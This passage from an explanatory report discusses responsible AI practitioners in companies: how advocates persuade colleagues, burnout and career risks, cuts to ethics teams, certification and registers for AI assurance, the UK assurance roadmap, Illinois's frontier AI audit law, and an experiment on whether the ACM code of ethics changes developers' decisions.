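Varanasi and Goyal describe other ways of working across disciplines. A UX researcher asked team members to argue for the values of someone in a different role, which exposed disagreements about diversity and inclusion before the team built anything. An engineer working on healthcare in India arranged visits to the communities that would use the system. Some companies offered 30-minute office hours with an expert and a facilitator. In one session, colleagues disagreed about how to make a system explainable and trustworthy. The facilitator asked them to imagine a woman who has had a miscarriage and sees a clear explanation of why she is getting content about babies. The example helped because engineers and designers could both understand it without knowing each other's vocabulary.

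It also matters whether experts belong to the team. Many of the RAI experts and UX practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed worked in central groups and "dropped in" on projects that had already begun, when basic decisions were harder to change. A permanent team member could raise a concern earlier, but would face the same deadlines as everyone else and might find it harder to object. Central experts also spread scarce knowledge across more products. A reasonable compromise is a permanent member who knows when to call the central group and does so before the team has settled what the product should do.

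None of these studies compared the products of mixed teams with those of versatile individuals, so the choice between them rests on indirect evidence. That evidence favours teams for most complex products, if each member learns enough about the neighbouring fields to ask useful questions. For example, an engineer should know that a difference in selection rates may be a legal problem, and a lawyer should know that "fair" can refer to several incompatible calculations.

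Teams also need some people who are good at working across disciplines, and companies should give them time and credit for it. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues suggest formal roles, training and performance targets that include this work. Google Research describes a dedicated responsible AI team for user experience, so at least one large company has formalized such work. But performance targets carry a risk. If a company counts workshops, employees will hold more of them, and a designer who spends a month helping an engineer understand one serious complaint may look unproductive.

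## Gaining support inside companies, and the personal cost

Suppose the engineer and the user researcher at the hypothetical hiring company finally understand each other. They agree that the model should stop marking people down for employment gaps, and estimate that retraining and testing it will take three weeks. They need the product manager's approval, but her boss judges her on whether the product launches on time.

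A responsible AI (RAI) advocate is an employee who tries to persuade colleagues and managers to take up responsible AI work, with or without an official mandate. Advocates may know exactly what is wrong and how to fix it but still depend on others for the time and authority to do so.

### Work without authority

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI, 11 of them as volunteers. Fourteen of the 26 did this work alone rather than in a team. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and some put their careers at risk by investigating models that their companies were about to release. Several interviewees thought colleagues listened to them because of their seniority. A data scientist who lacked seniority saw ethical problems, but the more senior people who made the decisions did not welcome scrutiny.

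Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, call people in this position "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to change how a company works through persuasion and personal relationships. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics workers and agreed with their aims, but problems arose when an ethical concern competed with something the company measured or had scheduled.

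Companies usually put launch dates ahead of ethical concerns. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when changes were most expensive. Companies also judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the platform's harms would cost the company more than reducing engagement would. He never saw evidence that concrete. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. An advocate who relies on personal relationships may have to start again after each reorganisation.

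The friendliness may be partly due to whom the advocates met. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that ethical issues rarely came up there. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

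A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process, in which teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. Interviewees mostly liked this process, under which a review no longer depended on somebody pushing for one. But the sample may leave out the people under the most pressure. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

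### When software engineers raise concerns

Most software engineers have no ethics role. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey in which 115 people described ethical concerns about software they had been asked to work on, whether or not it involved AI. The survey ran from May to August 2022, and 21 respondents also gave interviews. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

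Concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged the company's goals. One engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes at a time when several crane accidents had made everyone nervous, and his colleagues quickly investigated and found a data entry error. On another project, a client wanted software that rounded off the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, proposed that the software flag borderline properties for a further check. The client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

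The engineer noticed the problem and found a workable solution both times, but the people in charge wanted to fix only the crane simulation. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in raising his concern because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

Personal circumstances also limited what people could do:

- **Money.** Respondents with families to support or few savings found it harder to object. One interviewee felt free to act because he had received life insurance money after his father's death.
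- **Immigration status.** One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay in the United States to a job, often have to find new work very quickly or leave the country. They may take whatever is available.
- **Seniority.** Some people avoided a project by asking for a different one, but they felt that they needed seniority to ask. This also worked only at organisations with other projects to offer.

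Workplace culture had less predictable effects. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, but so did friendly ones, because employees did not want to upset someone they liked. One interviewee found it easier to object when he worked remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion.

In May 2022, Widder argued in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022) that engineers with unresolved concerns could find another job with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. Widder also invited readers to take a survey, apparently the same one, and the answers showed that leaving was much harder for some engineers than for others. Refusing or leaving also did not always stop the work. One company hired a replacement for a contractor who refused a job, while in another case the client cancelled the project after a contractor resigned.

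Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their survey can't show how common such concerns are. A larger survey from 2024 gives some idea. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers in Oslo found that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Some of them may think such a tool is justified, in which case building it wouldn't go against their conscience.

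### How advocates persuade colleagues

For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 people who considered themselves responsible AI (RAI) advocates. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. Only eight had RAI in their job description. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work. The researchers don't give dates for the interviews, but they probably took place in 2023 or 2024, since the advocates had already dealt with the first generative AI features.

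The advocates described five difficulties and 14 ways of dealing with them:

| Difficulty | What advocates do |
|---|---|
| Colleagues have not heard of responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; give real or personal examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to company policy; connect it with existing values, such as privacy |
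| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Offer a partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the term "RAI"; talk through what could go wrong |
| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Ask people with different expertise; describe the concern briefly and concretely |
| Nobody is sure how to fix it | Accept small improvements; draw on a network of other advocates |

One advocate adapted to executives by using a management scheme that rates progress as "crawl", "walk" or "run". The advocate showed them a table with about 50 rows, all red and at "crawl". When the executives asked how to get to "walk", the advocate answered with a prepared timeline and a request for the number of staff it would take.

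Another advocate told a team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was already a responsible AI measure because it protected privacy. People who think they have started may be more willing to continue, though they may also conclude that they have done enough.

Some advocates avoided the term "RAI" because it started arguments. One would instead ask colleagues to imagine the product in a year, with three particular things happening, and then ask how they could reduce the risk. At the hiring company, the user researcher could ask the product manager to imagine that a rejected applicant has sued the company and asked for its test results. They could discuss what those results would show without first agreeing on whether the model is unfair.

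Company policy gave advocates some authority, but many preferred to use it sparingly. One compared policy to a hammer and recommended tapping the nail just enough to hold it in place, then letting someone else drive it in. This means mentioning a rule early and giving the team a chance to work out how to meet it before threatening to block a launch.

Advocates also prepared material for allies to use. One said a sympathetic manager needs "a tangible thing", such as a single page or short slide deck that explains the problem and proposes a solution. The manager can then make the case in meetings the advocate doesn't attend.

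Careful preparation did not always help. The same advocate, who had grown up in East Africa, once presented a business argument about customers' concerns to an executive. The executive kept bringing the conversation back to race and took the presentation as an accusation that the technology was racist.

Duran and colleagues did not measure whether any of these methods worked. They call comparisons with security and privacy "effective" based on the advocates' own accounts, and an advocate may credit a presentation for a decision that the executive had already made. A researcher could test the methods by giving 200 product managers the same evidence of a biased model, along with a randomly assigned moral argument, business argument or reminder of company policy as the reason to fix it. The researcher could then compare how many weeks of engineering time each group approved.

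### Ethics as good business

Many advocates present responsible AI as a way to make better products and more money. An ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them "make a better product". For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their employers to take responsible AI seriously. All 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all had seen responsible AI gain priority when someone presented it as useful to the company.

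Critics object that this approach leaves the company's priorities unchanged. For example, one practitioner worked with a team that wanted as much data as possible, and persuaded it to make its product more transparent by arguing that users would then talk more and provide more data. Users may have gained a clearer explanation, but the argument also gave the team another reason to collect as much data as it could.

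The approach also fails when a harm costs the company nothing. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues suggested that her team's virtual reality software should offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand. Her colleagues replied that nobody had asked for it. The payday lender's employee faced an even harder case because the harm he saw was how the company made its money.

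A business case that succeeds at first can fail later. Suppose fixing the hiring model would cost $60,000, and without the fix the company has a 10% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination claim. The expected loss is $100,000, so the fix is worth the money. If a court ruling later reduces the chance to 4%, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the fix would cost more than the expected loss, even though the model would still reject just as many mothers.

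Advocates reply that without compromise they would often achieve nothing. One practitioner told Wang and colleagues that advocates who refuse to compromise get ignored, and said of the team's role, "We try to be a steering wheel." A machine learning researcher interviewed by Widder and colleagues worried that his project on facial identification, which works out who is in a photograph, could lead to surveillance and biased results. He did not have to convince his managers that surveillance was wrong, because they switched to checking whether two photographs show the same person after he told them the team was too small for such a difficult project.

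That is a good reply for an employee with two weeks until a launch and no power to delay it, but it is a poor basis for company policy because it can't address the most profitable harms. The managers in the facial identification case could also return to the original plan once they had hired more people.

Advocates can make a moral argument as well as a business one. One practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues found that moral appeals often worked. The hiring engineer could give the product manager both reasons and record both in the decision, so that the company would not automatically drop the fix if the legal risk changed.

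Companies can also set limits that don't depend on persuasion. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups proposed that employees, oversight committees and outside investors should all be able to veto an AI system, and that no other consideration should override a veto. Vetoes would cover harms that a company has no business reason to prevent, but having so many could also stop useful products over weak objections. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues described a more modest version, in which a review committee sets a minimum standard that products must meet before release.

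### Burnout and personal risk

Duran and colleagues found that advocacy exhausted many of the people who did it. They spent their own time preparing plans and then had to ask for resources "over and over again". One said this hurt their self-esteem. None had formal training in negotiation. Many cared deeply about the work, so a refusal felt personal. They were also frustrated by leaders who praised responsible AI but left it out of staff performance targets.

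One advocate coped by working mainly with colleagues who already cared. Ali et al. also found ethics workers who stopped dealing with indifferent teams. This makes sense for a tired person with limited time, but the teams most likely to overlook a harm then get the least help.

Engineers outside ethics roles described more severe distress. The man who quit over the insurance software told Widder and colleagues that he had vomited in the car park before going to work. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after his concerns led nowhere. Finding allies seemed to help. One person used the staff directory to look for colleagues with similar interests and started reading and discussion groups.

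Advocates can also lose their jobs or damage their careers. Dave, a participant in the study by Ali and colleagues, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that he would one day find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection from the company. Professional bodies offer members some support in such conflicts.

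Ali and colleagues conclude that the risk is greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening and stay diplomatic when colleagues responded with hostility. This seems to conflict with the survey by Olson and colleagues, in which women and Black respondents more often felt valued, but many of those respondents lived in South Africa. Ayesha's account is more relevant to American technology companies, although it is only one person's experience.

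The difficulty of changing teams adds to the strain. A practitioner told Wang and colleagues that an engineer with a bad manager can usually move to another team, but a company often has only one responsible AI team. A responsible AI practitioner with a bad manager may therefore have to leave the company, which then loses their knowledge.

These interviews show how advocacy can lead to burnout, but not how often. The researchers did not compare advocates with other technology workers, who may also face tight deadlines and frequent refusals. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, but the researchers do not say why.

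### Cuts to ethics teams

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* recounts that Google fired Timnit Gebru in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental harms and biases of ever larger language models. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited her case as evidence of the risk marginalised employees take.

Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams, journalists reported in 2023. It defended the decision by saying it had broken up the central team and moved people into product teams. Specialists on a product team can raise concerns earlier, but the people Microsoft laid off could not advise any team.

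Three of the 16 practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2023 described hiring pauses or other effects of a weak economy, which left staff with more work and made it easier to neglect responsible AI. But seven thought that publicity about how other companies treated their ethics teams gave their own employer a chance to stand out. One added that it was easier to compete with richer companies on responsibility than on generative AI. Another warned that a company could claim to be responsible without doing much, because nobody agrees on how much is enough.

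As of late 2026, it is unclear whether ethics teams have recovered. The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues describes a continuing shift towards dedicated RAI posts, while ISACA's latest survey suggests that privacy teams are shrinking. Neither shows how many teams have the authority to delay a launch, which matters more than team size. A company could add ten ethics specialists across its product teams and still have nobody who can overrule a product manager.

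### How computing students choose employers

The support an advocate can find also depends on who joins the industry. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, published in May 2026, reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important:

| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
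| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethics came last of the six named considerations, ahead only of "other". Nearly all respondents had received some ethics teaching, so a lack of courses does not explain the low ranking. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, although the figures for Canada (67%) and the United States (76%) imply a somewhat higher share.

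Students may have had concerns despite the low rank. The researchers asked respondents about five issues: military use, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health. When respondents were worried about an issue but had applied to a company connected with it, the researchers presented examples and asked for an explanation. Just 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply.

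Some of the others said that pay and prestige mattered more, or that every large company did such things. Several argued that someone else would take the job if they didn't. Canadian students in particular described being desperate for work. They are in a very different position from the engineers in Widder's 2022 essay, who could supposedly change jobs without losing much. A new graduate who struggled to find a first job will probably hesitate to risk it over a biased model.

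The students also thought other people in computing cared less than they did. 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about their work being used for military purposes, but the students estimated that only 17% of the field felt this way. 22% reported strong concern about privacy, but only 1% thought strong concern was the usual view in the field. If this pattern continues at work, an engineer may keep quiet about a problem because she wrongly assumes her colleagues don't mind it.

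However, the students may be right about the field. The researchers recruited volunteers through professors, university departments and Reddit, and acknowledge that people who complete unpaid surveys are often more socially engaged than others. The survey also covered students looking for computing jobs in general and did not ask about discrimination by AI systems. Its findings apply more to the future colleagues RAI advocates will have to persuade than to the advocates themselves.

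## Certification, codes of ethics and competency standards

Some of the computing students who had concerns about an employer said that someone else would take the job if they didn't. A doctor can answer this argument more easily than an engineer. If a doctor refuses to falsify a patient's records, the hospital can ask a colleague, but the colleague would also risk losing their licence. An engineer who refuses to launch a biased hiring model has no reason to expect that a replacement would face the same risk.

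Professional bodies, training providers and the UK government want to turn at least part of RAI work into a profession. Members of a profession share a body of knowledge, and people have to show that they have it before they can join. Members also owe duties that someone can enforce, and a professional body can discipline or expel those who break them. By these criteria, RAI work was not yet a profession in late 2026:

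| Feature | Medicine | RAI work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed knowledge | Standard medical training | No agreed list of competencies |
| Controlled entry | Doctors need a licence | Anyone can do the work; certificates and registers are voluntary |
| Enforceable duties | Doctors must put patients' interests first | Codes of ethics are mostly advisory, and the newer legal duties fall on companies |
| Discipline | Medical boards can stop a doctor from practising | A register can remove people, but they can carry on working |

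### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles closely resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles work in medicine because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacked four things medicine has.

The first is a common aim. Doctors disagree about treatment, but they all have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. Employees of a technology company owe their main duty to its shareholders. At the hypothetical hiring company, the rejected applicants are not even customers.

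AI development lacks a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it as values changed and doctors' failures came to light. Computing's codes are short and theoretical by comparison, and AI developers come from many disciplines with different ideas of their obligations.

Medicine also has proven ways to turn principles into practice. Ethics committees and professional boards decide difficult cases, and their decisions guide other doctors. AI developers mostly have to work out for themselves what "fairness" requires. For example, an engineer building a hiring system would have to choose between equal opportunity and disparate impact herself.

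Medicine can hold individuals accountable. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates this point and asks who standards for AI could be imposed on. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest computing societies, applies its code to everyone in computing, including non-members. But an article in *Communications of the ACM* describes the code as "aspirational guidance" rather than a rigid set of rules.

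Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals have budgets too, and that doctors have committed atrocities despite their codes, but argues that strict regulation stops hospitals from putting money too far ahead of patients.

His comparison fits developers better than RAI specialists. An engineer may work on advertising one year and medical imaging the next, so it is hard to identify an aim she shares with her colleagues. AI auditors all want to find out whether a system is safe and fair, which is closer to the common aim doctors have. Medicine is also a very high standard for such a young field. Privacy work has become a recognised occupation within a few decades, without most of medicine's institutions.

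### What a certificate shows

A certificate shows that someone has completed a course or passed an exam. A register lists people who meet a professional standard, and its owner can remove them. Accreditation is a check on an organisation, such as one that issues certificates or carries out audits.

In April 2025 techUK listed nine short courses and certificates in AI ethics, governance and safety, each taking between 6 and 30 hours. The IAPP's AI governance certificate came with 13 hours of training. According to techUK, this covered AI governance, reducing risk, improving compliance and putting controls in place "to enhance brand loyalty". A privacy lawyer could learn in that time how to set up a review process, but would have little time to practise testing a model or interviewing the people it affects.

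The IAPP's training is also meant mainly for people who govern AI inside their own organisation. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, point out that internal and outside assurance have different aims, so a scheme designed for outside auditors may not suit internal teams. The reverse is probably also true, since an outside auditor's job is to check other people's claims. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance (the checking of AI systems), model evaluation, technical standards or training. Nearly all thought certification would be useful in some form, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation.

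IST (2023), a UK professional body, lets AI practitioners join a register if they meet a standard of knowledge and competence. To stay on it, they must keep up their professional development and follow a code of conduct. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, says in *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* that its Chartered IT Professional standard now recognises expertise in AI.

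Employers may struggle to tell good certificates from bad ones. One person told Groves and colleagues that some "just look nice" while others imply real ability, "but it's hard to know which".

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose 100 people apply for an audit job and 40 of them could do it well. If 32 of those 40 and 36 of the other 60 hold a certificate, a certificate holder has a 47% chance of being good at the job (32/68), only slightly better than the 40% chance for an applicant picked at random. If the same 32 capable applicants but only 12 of the weaker 60 passed a harder exam, the chance would rise to 73% (32/44).

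Groves and colleagues interviewed one person who said that many experts already in the field didn't need another certificate. If these experts don't get one, holding the certificate could even count against people, because it may suggest that they are new to the work.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found it difficult to determine the quality of certificates in AI assurance. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. This suggests that DSIT had no good evidence that certificate holders do better work. The IAPP or BCS could produce some fairly cheaply. Before releasing exam results, either body could ask 200 candidates to audit the same AI system with known faults, then check whether those who passed the exam found more faults than those who failed. The test wouldn't need to show whether the course taught them this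 skill, because an employer only needs to know that they have it.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) estimated that AI assurance already employed about 12,500 people in the UK, and reported that assurance firms struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and governance. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

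To improve quality, DSIT considered supporting schemes to certify or register individual practitioners, certify processes such as bias audits, or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It also worried that certifying a process might suggest agreement on best practice where none exists.

That worry also applies to certifying people, since an examiner has to decide what counts as a right answer. Groves and colleagues' interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but not on how much of each or how to apply it. DSIT partly avoided this problem by planning for a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework before considering a certificate or register, perhaps starting with auditors.

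The group, called the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started work about nine months after the roadmap. In June 2026, techUK announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that BCS would chair the consortium and that techUK would lead an advisory group for industry. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that co-published *Going pro?*.

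BCS lists these results for the consortium's first year:

- a skills and competencies framework;
- a voluntary code of ethics, probably with a register of people who follow it;
- a list of the information that assurance providers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on recognising UK qualifications abroad;
- recommendations on how to build the profession.

The list of information may prove as useful as the code, because clients often don't want to show an auditor their training data or model, and even a highly competent auditor can't test them without access.

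By early December 2026 the consortium appears to have published neither the code nor the skills framework. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for an event on 28 September, described both as underway and noted that the field still had no professional body to uphold standards. The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027, so neither document is overdue. Meanwhile, people are entering the work without them. One speaker quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, said, "There's no university course for this."

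BCS has been campaigning for registration and recommends making it mandatory for AI practitioners. It has a stake in the outcome, since it sells courses and already grants chartered status. In a YouGov survey for BCS of more than 2,000 UK adults, 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. According to the Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025), 75% would trust an IT professional more if they were on a public register. Only 50% thought that an independent body, such as BCS, should uphold the standards.

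Registration was popular among survey respondents, but the published questions gave them little reason to oppose it. At least one question compared IT professionals to doctors and lawyers, and none of the published questions mentioned what registration would cost or whom it might exclude.

Four out of five BCS members also want recognised ethics training or certification, according to a speech by BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026). Logan argued that professionals sometimes have to challenge a decision "even if doing so is awkward". Even if a voluntary code requires this, it can't prevent their employer from firing them for it.

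### Who is qualified to audit an AI company

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, has made the question of qualifications more urgent. From 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest AI models must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require this.

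The Act sets out requirements for the auditor:

- It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of these models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
- The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
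- The report must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

These rules are more specific about independence than about skill. They name no licence, certificate or professional body. They require the firm, rather than the person in charge, to have experience, so an accountant who knows little about AI could sign the report if her firm had hired AI safety experts before.

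This may be sensible, because few individuals have all the skills. ICAEW makes the same point in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* about a related kind of audit, which requires knowledge of AI, auditing, ethics, law and the client's industry. A team can combine these skills, but its members then have to understand one another, which is difficult across disciplines.

Few firms are likely to qualify as auditors at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor now and to consider cybersecurity auditors.

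A shortage of auditors gives qualified auditors more bargaining power, but also makes it harder for a developer or regulator to reject a weak one. The first few audits will probably determine what "demonstrated competence" means, unless Illinois issues guidance or a professional body writes a standard first.

The Act will create demand for a small number of highly specialised auditors but will do little for RAI practitioners in general. It applies to very few companies and concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an auditor could approve a developer without checking whether its models treat mothers fairly.

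While the EU's AI Act was still in draft, the IAPP predicted that organisations would soon need hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals. It based this on the rapid growth of privacy work after laws such as the GDPR required organisations to appoint qualified people. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on lawmakers requiring companies to appoint someone, and the Illinois audits require only a few outside firms.

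### An experiment with a code of ethics

A code of ethics is much cheaper to produce than a licensing system, so it would be useful to know whether reading one changes what people do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

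McNamara and colleagues asked the participants to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned 78 participants to read that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code, along with a short version of the code. The other 90 read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

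The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less whenever they detected a test. The table shows how many participants would have written the test-evading software:

| Group | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
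| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The experiment had too few professionals to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 27 percentage points in a given situation, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, which may have influenced its answers. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

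More than four in ten professionals who had seen the ACM's principles would still have written software to cheat a test. This is evidence against the idea that companies can improve decisions just by showing employees a code.

News stories may work better than codes of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may already have been more interested in ethics. But the finding fits the experiment with "sticky stories", in which vivid accounts of harm led practitioners to spend longer looking for problems.

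The experiment did not test whether a code helps people notice a dilemma or persuade others to act on their view. Each situation presented participants with a dilemma, and they had no manager to convince. The developer whose colleagues accepted his password rule only when he cited a guideline already knew what he wanted to do, and he used the guideline to persuade them. A fuller test would put developers in teams, give some of them a code to cite, and record how often they win an argument with a manager.

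### The case for professional standards

Supporters of professional standards think such standards would make career paths clearer. techUK found that companies lacked agreed definitions of RAI roles, that practitioners had no structured career paths, and that employers had little guidance on which qualifications were meaningful. A skills framework could help with all three problems without requiring a licence or exam. It could show graduates what to learn and give employers an alternative to copying requirements from old job advertisements.

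Standards could also protect clients from bad work, but probably only if someone enforces them. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to act against certified practitioners who violate professional norms. Otherwise, an auditor who approves a dangerous system could keep her certificate and continue auditing for other clients.

Enforcement would be easier for auditors than for developers. Mittelstadt points out that large teams build AI systems, so problems can rarely be traced to one person or decision. An audit report, by contrast, has a lead auditor who signs it, and a professional body could ask whether she ran the tests she reported, much as it might examine an accountant's work. This is a better reason to start with auditing than DSIT's observation that auditing is relatively mature.

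The most ambitious argument is that a profession would support people who refuse bad orders. Suppose the law required a registered professional to approve every hiring model. The engineer at the hypothetical company could tell the product manager that she, or any registered replacement, would lose their registration if they approved the model. The manager would have to fix the model or delay the launch. This would give the engineer some of the authority that RAI advocates usually lack.

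A voluntary code doesn't have this effect, because the manager can give the task to someone who hasn't signed the code. Compulsory registration could also hurt the engineer, who might face an investigation for approving the model even if her company hid the evidence of discrimination from her.

Legal protection can support people who don't belong to an established profession. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Illinois law requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, give those who do monthly updates, and send directors a quarterly summary. The law also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose certain dangers to the authorities. But it covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't help an engineer who objects to how a model treats mothers.

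### The case against

Entry requirements could keep out people who helped build the field. Most of the RAI managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had non-technical degrees, so requiring a computer science degree would exclude them. Requiring a master's in AI ethics would exclude people who couldn't afford a year or two of study. DSIT considers diversity especially important in assurance because auditors have to challenge the assumptions behind a system.

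This objection applies more to badly designed requirements than to standards in general. Admission to a register can depend on what people can do instead of where they learned it. Groves and colleagues recommend a certificate with separate tracks for different specialisms, and one of their interviewees suggested different levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. Separate tracks would reduce the risk that someone with a general certificate approves a medical or financial system without understanding the field. But more tracks mean more exams to write, and these would need frequent updates because techniques for testing AI change quickly.

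Certificates, like short company courses, favour what is easy to mark, which could push ethics work towards the compliance checklists that techUK worries about. People told Groves and colleagues that companies could meet some process standards with superficial effort.

Examiners could reduce this problem by testing whether candidates notice ethical problems without being prompted. They could use a task like Boyd's, in which participants examined a dataset and a client's request before anyone asked them about ethics. The exam would cost more than a multiple-choice test because several examiners would have to read each answer, but it would measure skills much closer to those used on the job.

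A separate responsible AI profession could make it easier for everyone else to deny responsibility for the work. Engineers in the study by Widder and Nafus already thought that preventing harm was someone else's job, and a certified ethics specialist would give them a specific person to assign it to. Outside auditors can't fully replace engineers who care about the result, because auditors usually arrive after the engineers have made many of the important choices.

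BCS's proposal to register AI practitioners in general would address this better than a profession for assurance specialists alone. An engineer who trains a hiring model would then have duties of her own and couldn't leave all responsibility to the auditor. But registration would affect far more people, and their work varies so much that a single standard might become too vague to enforce. BCS has suggested starting with public sector technology roles, where the government, as the employer, could require registration without a new law.
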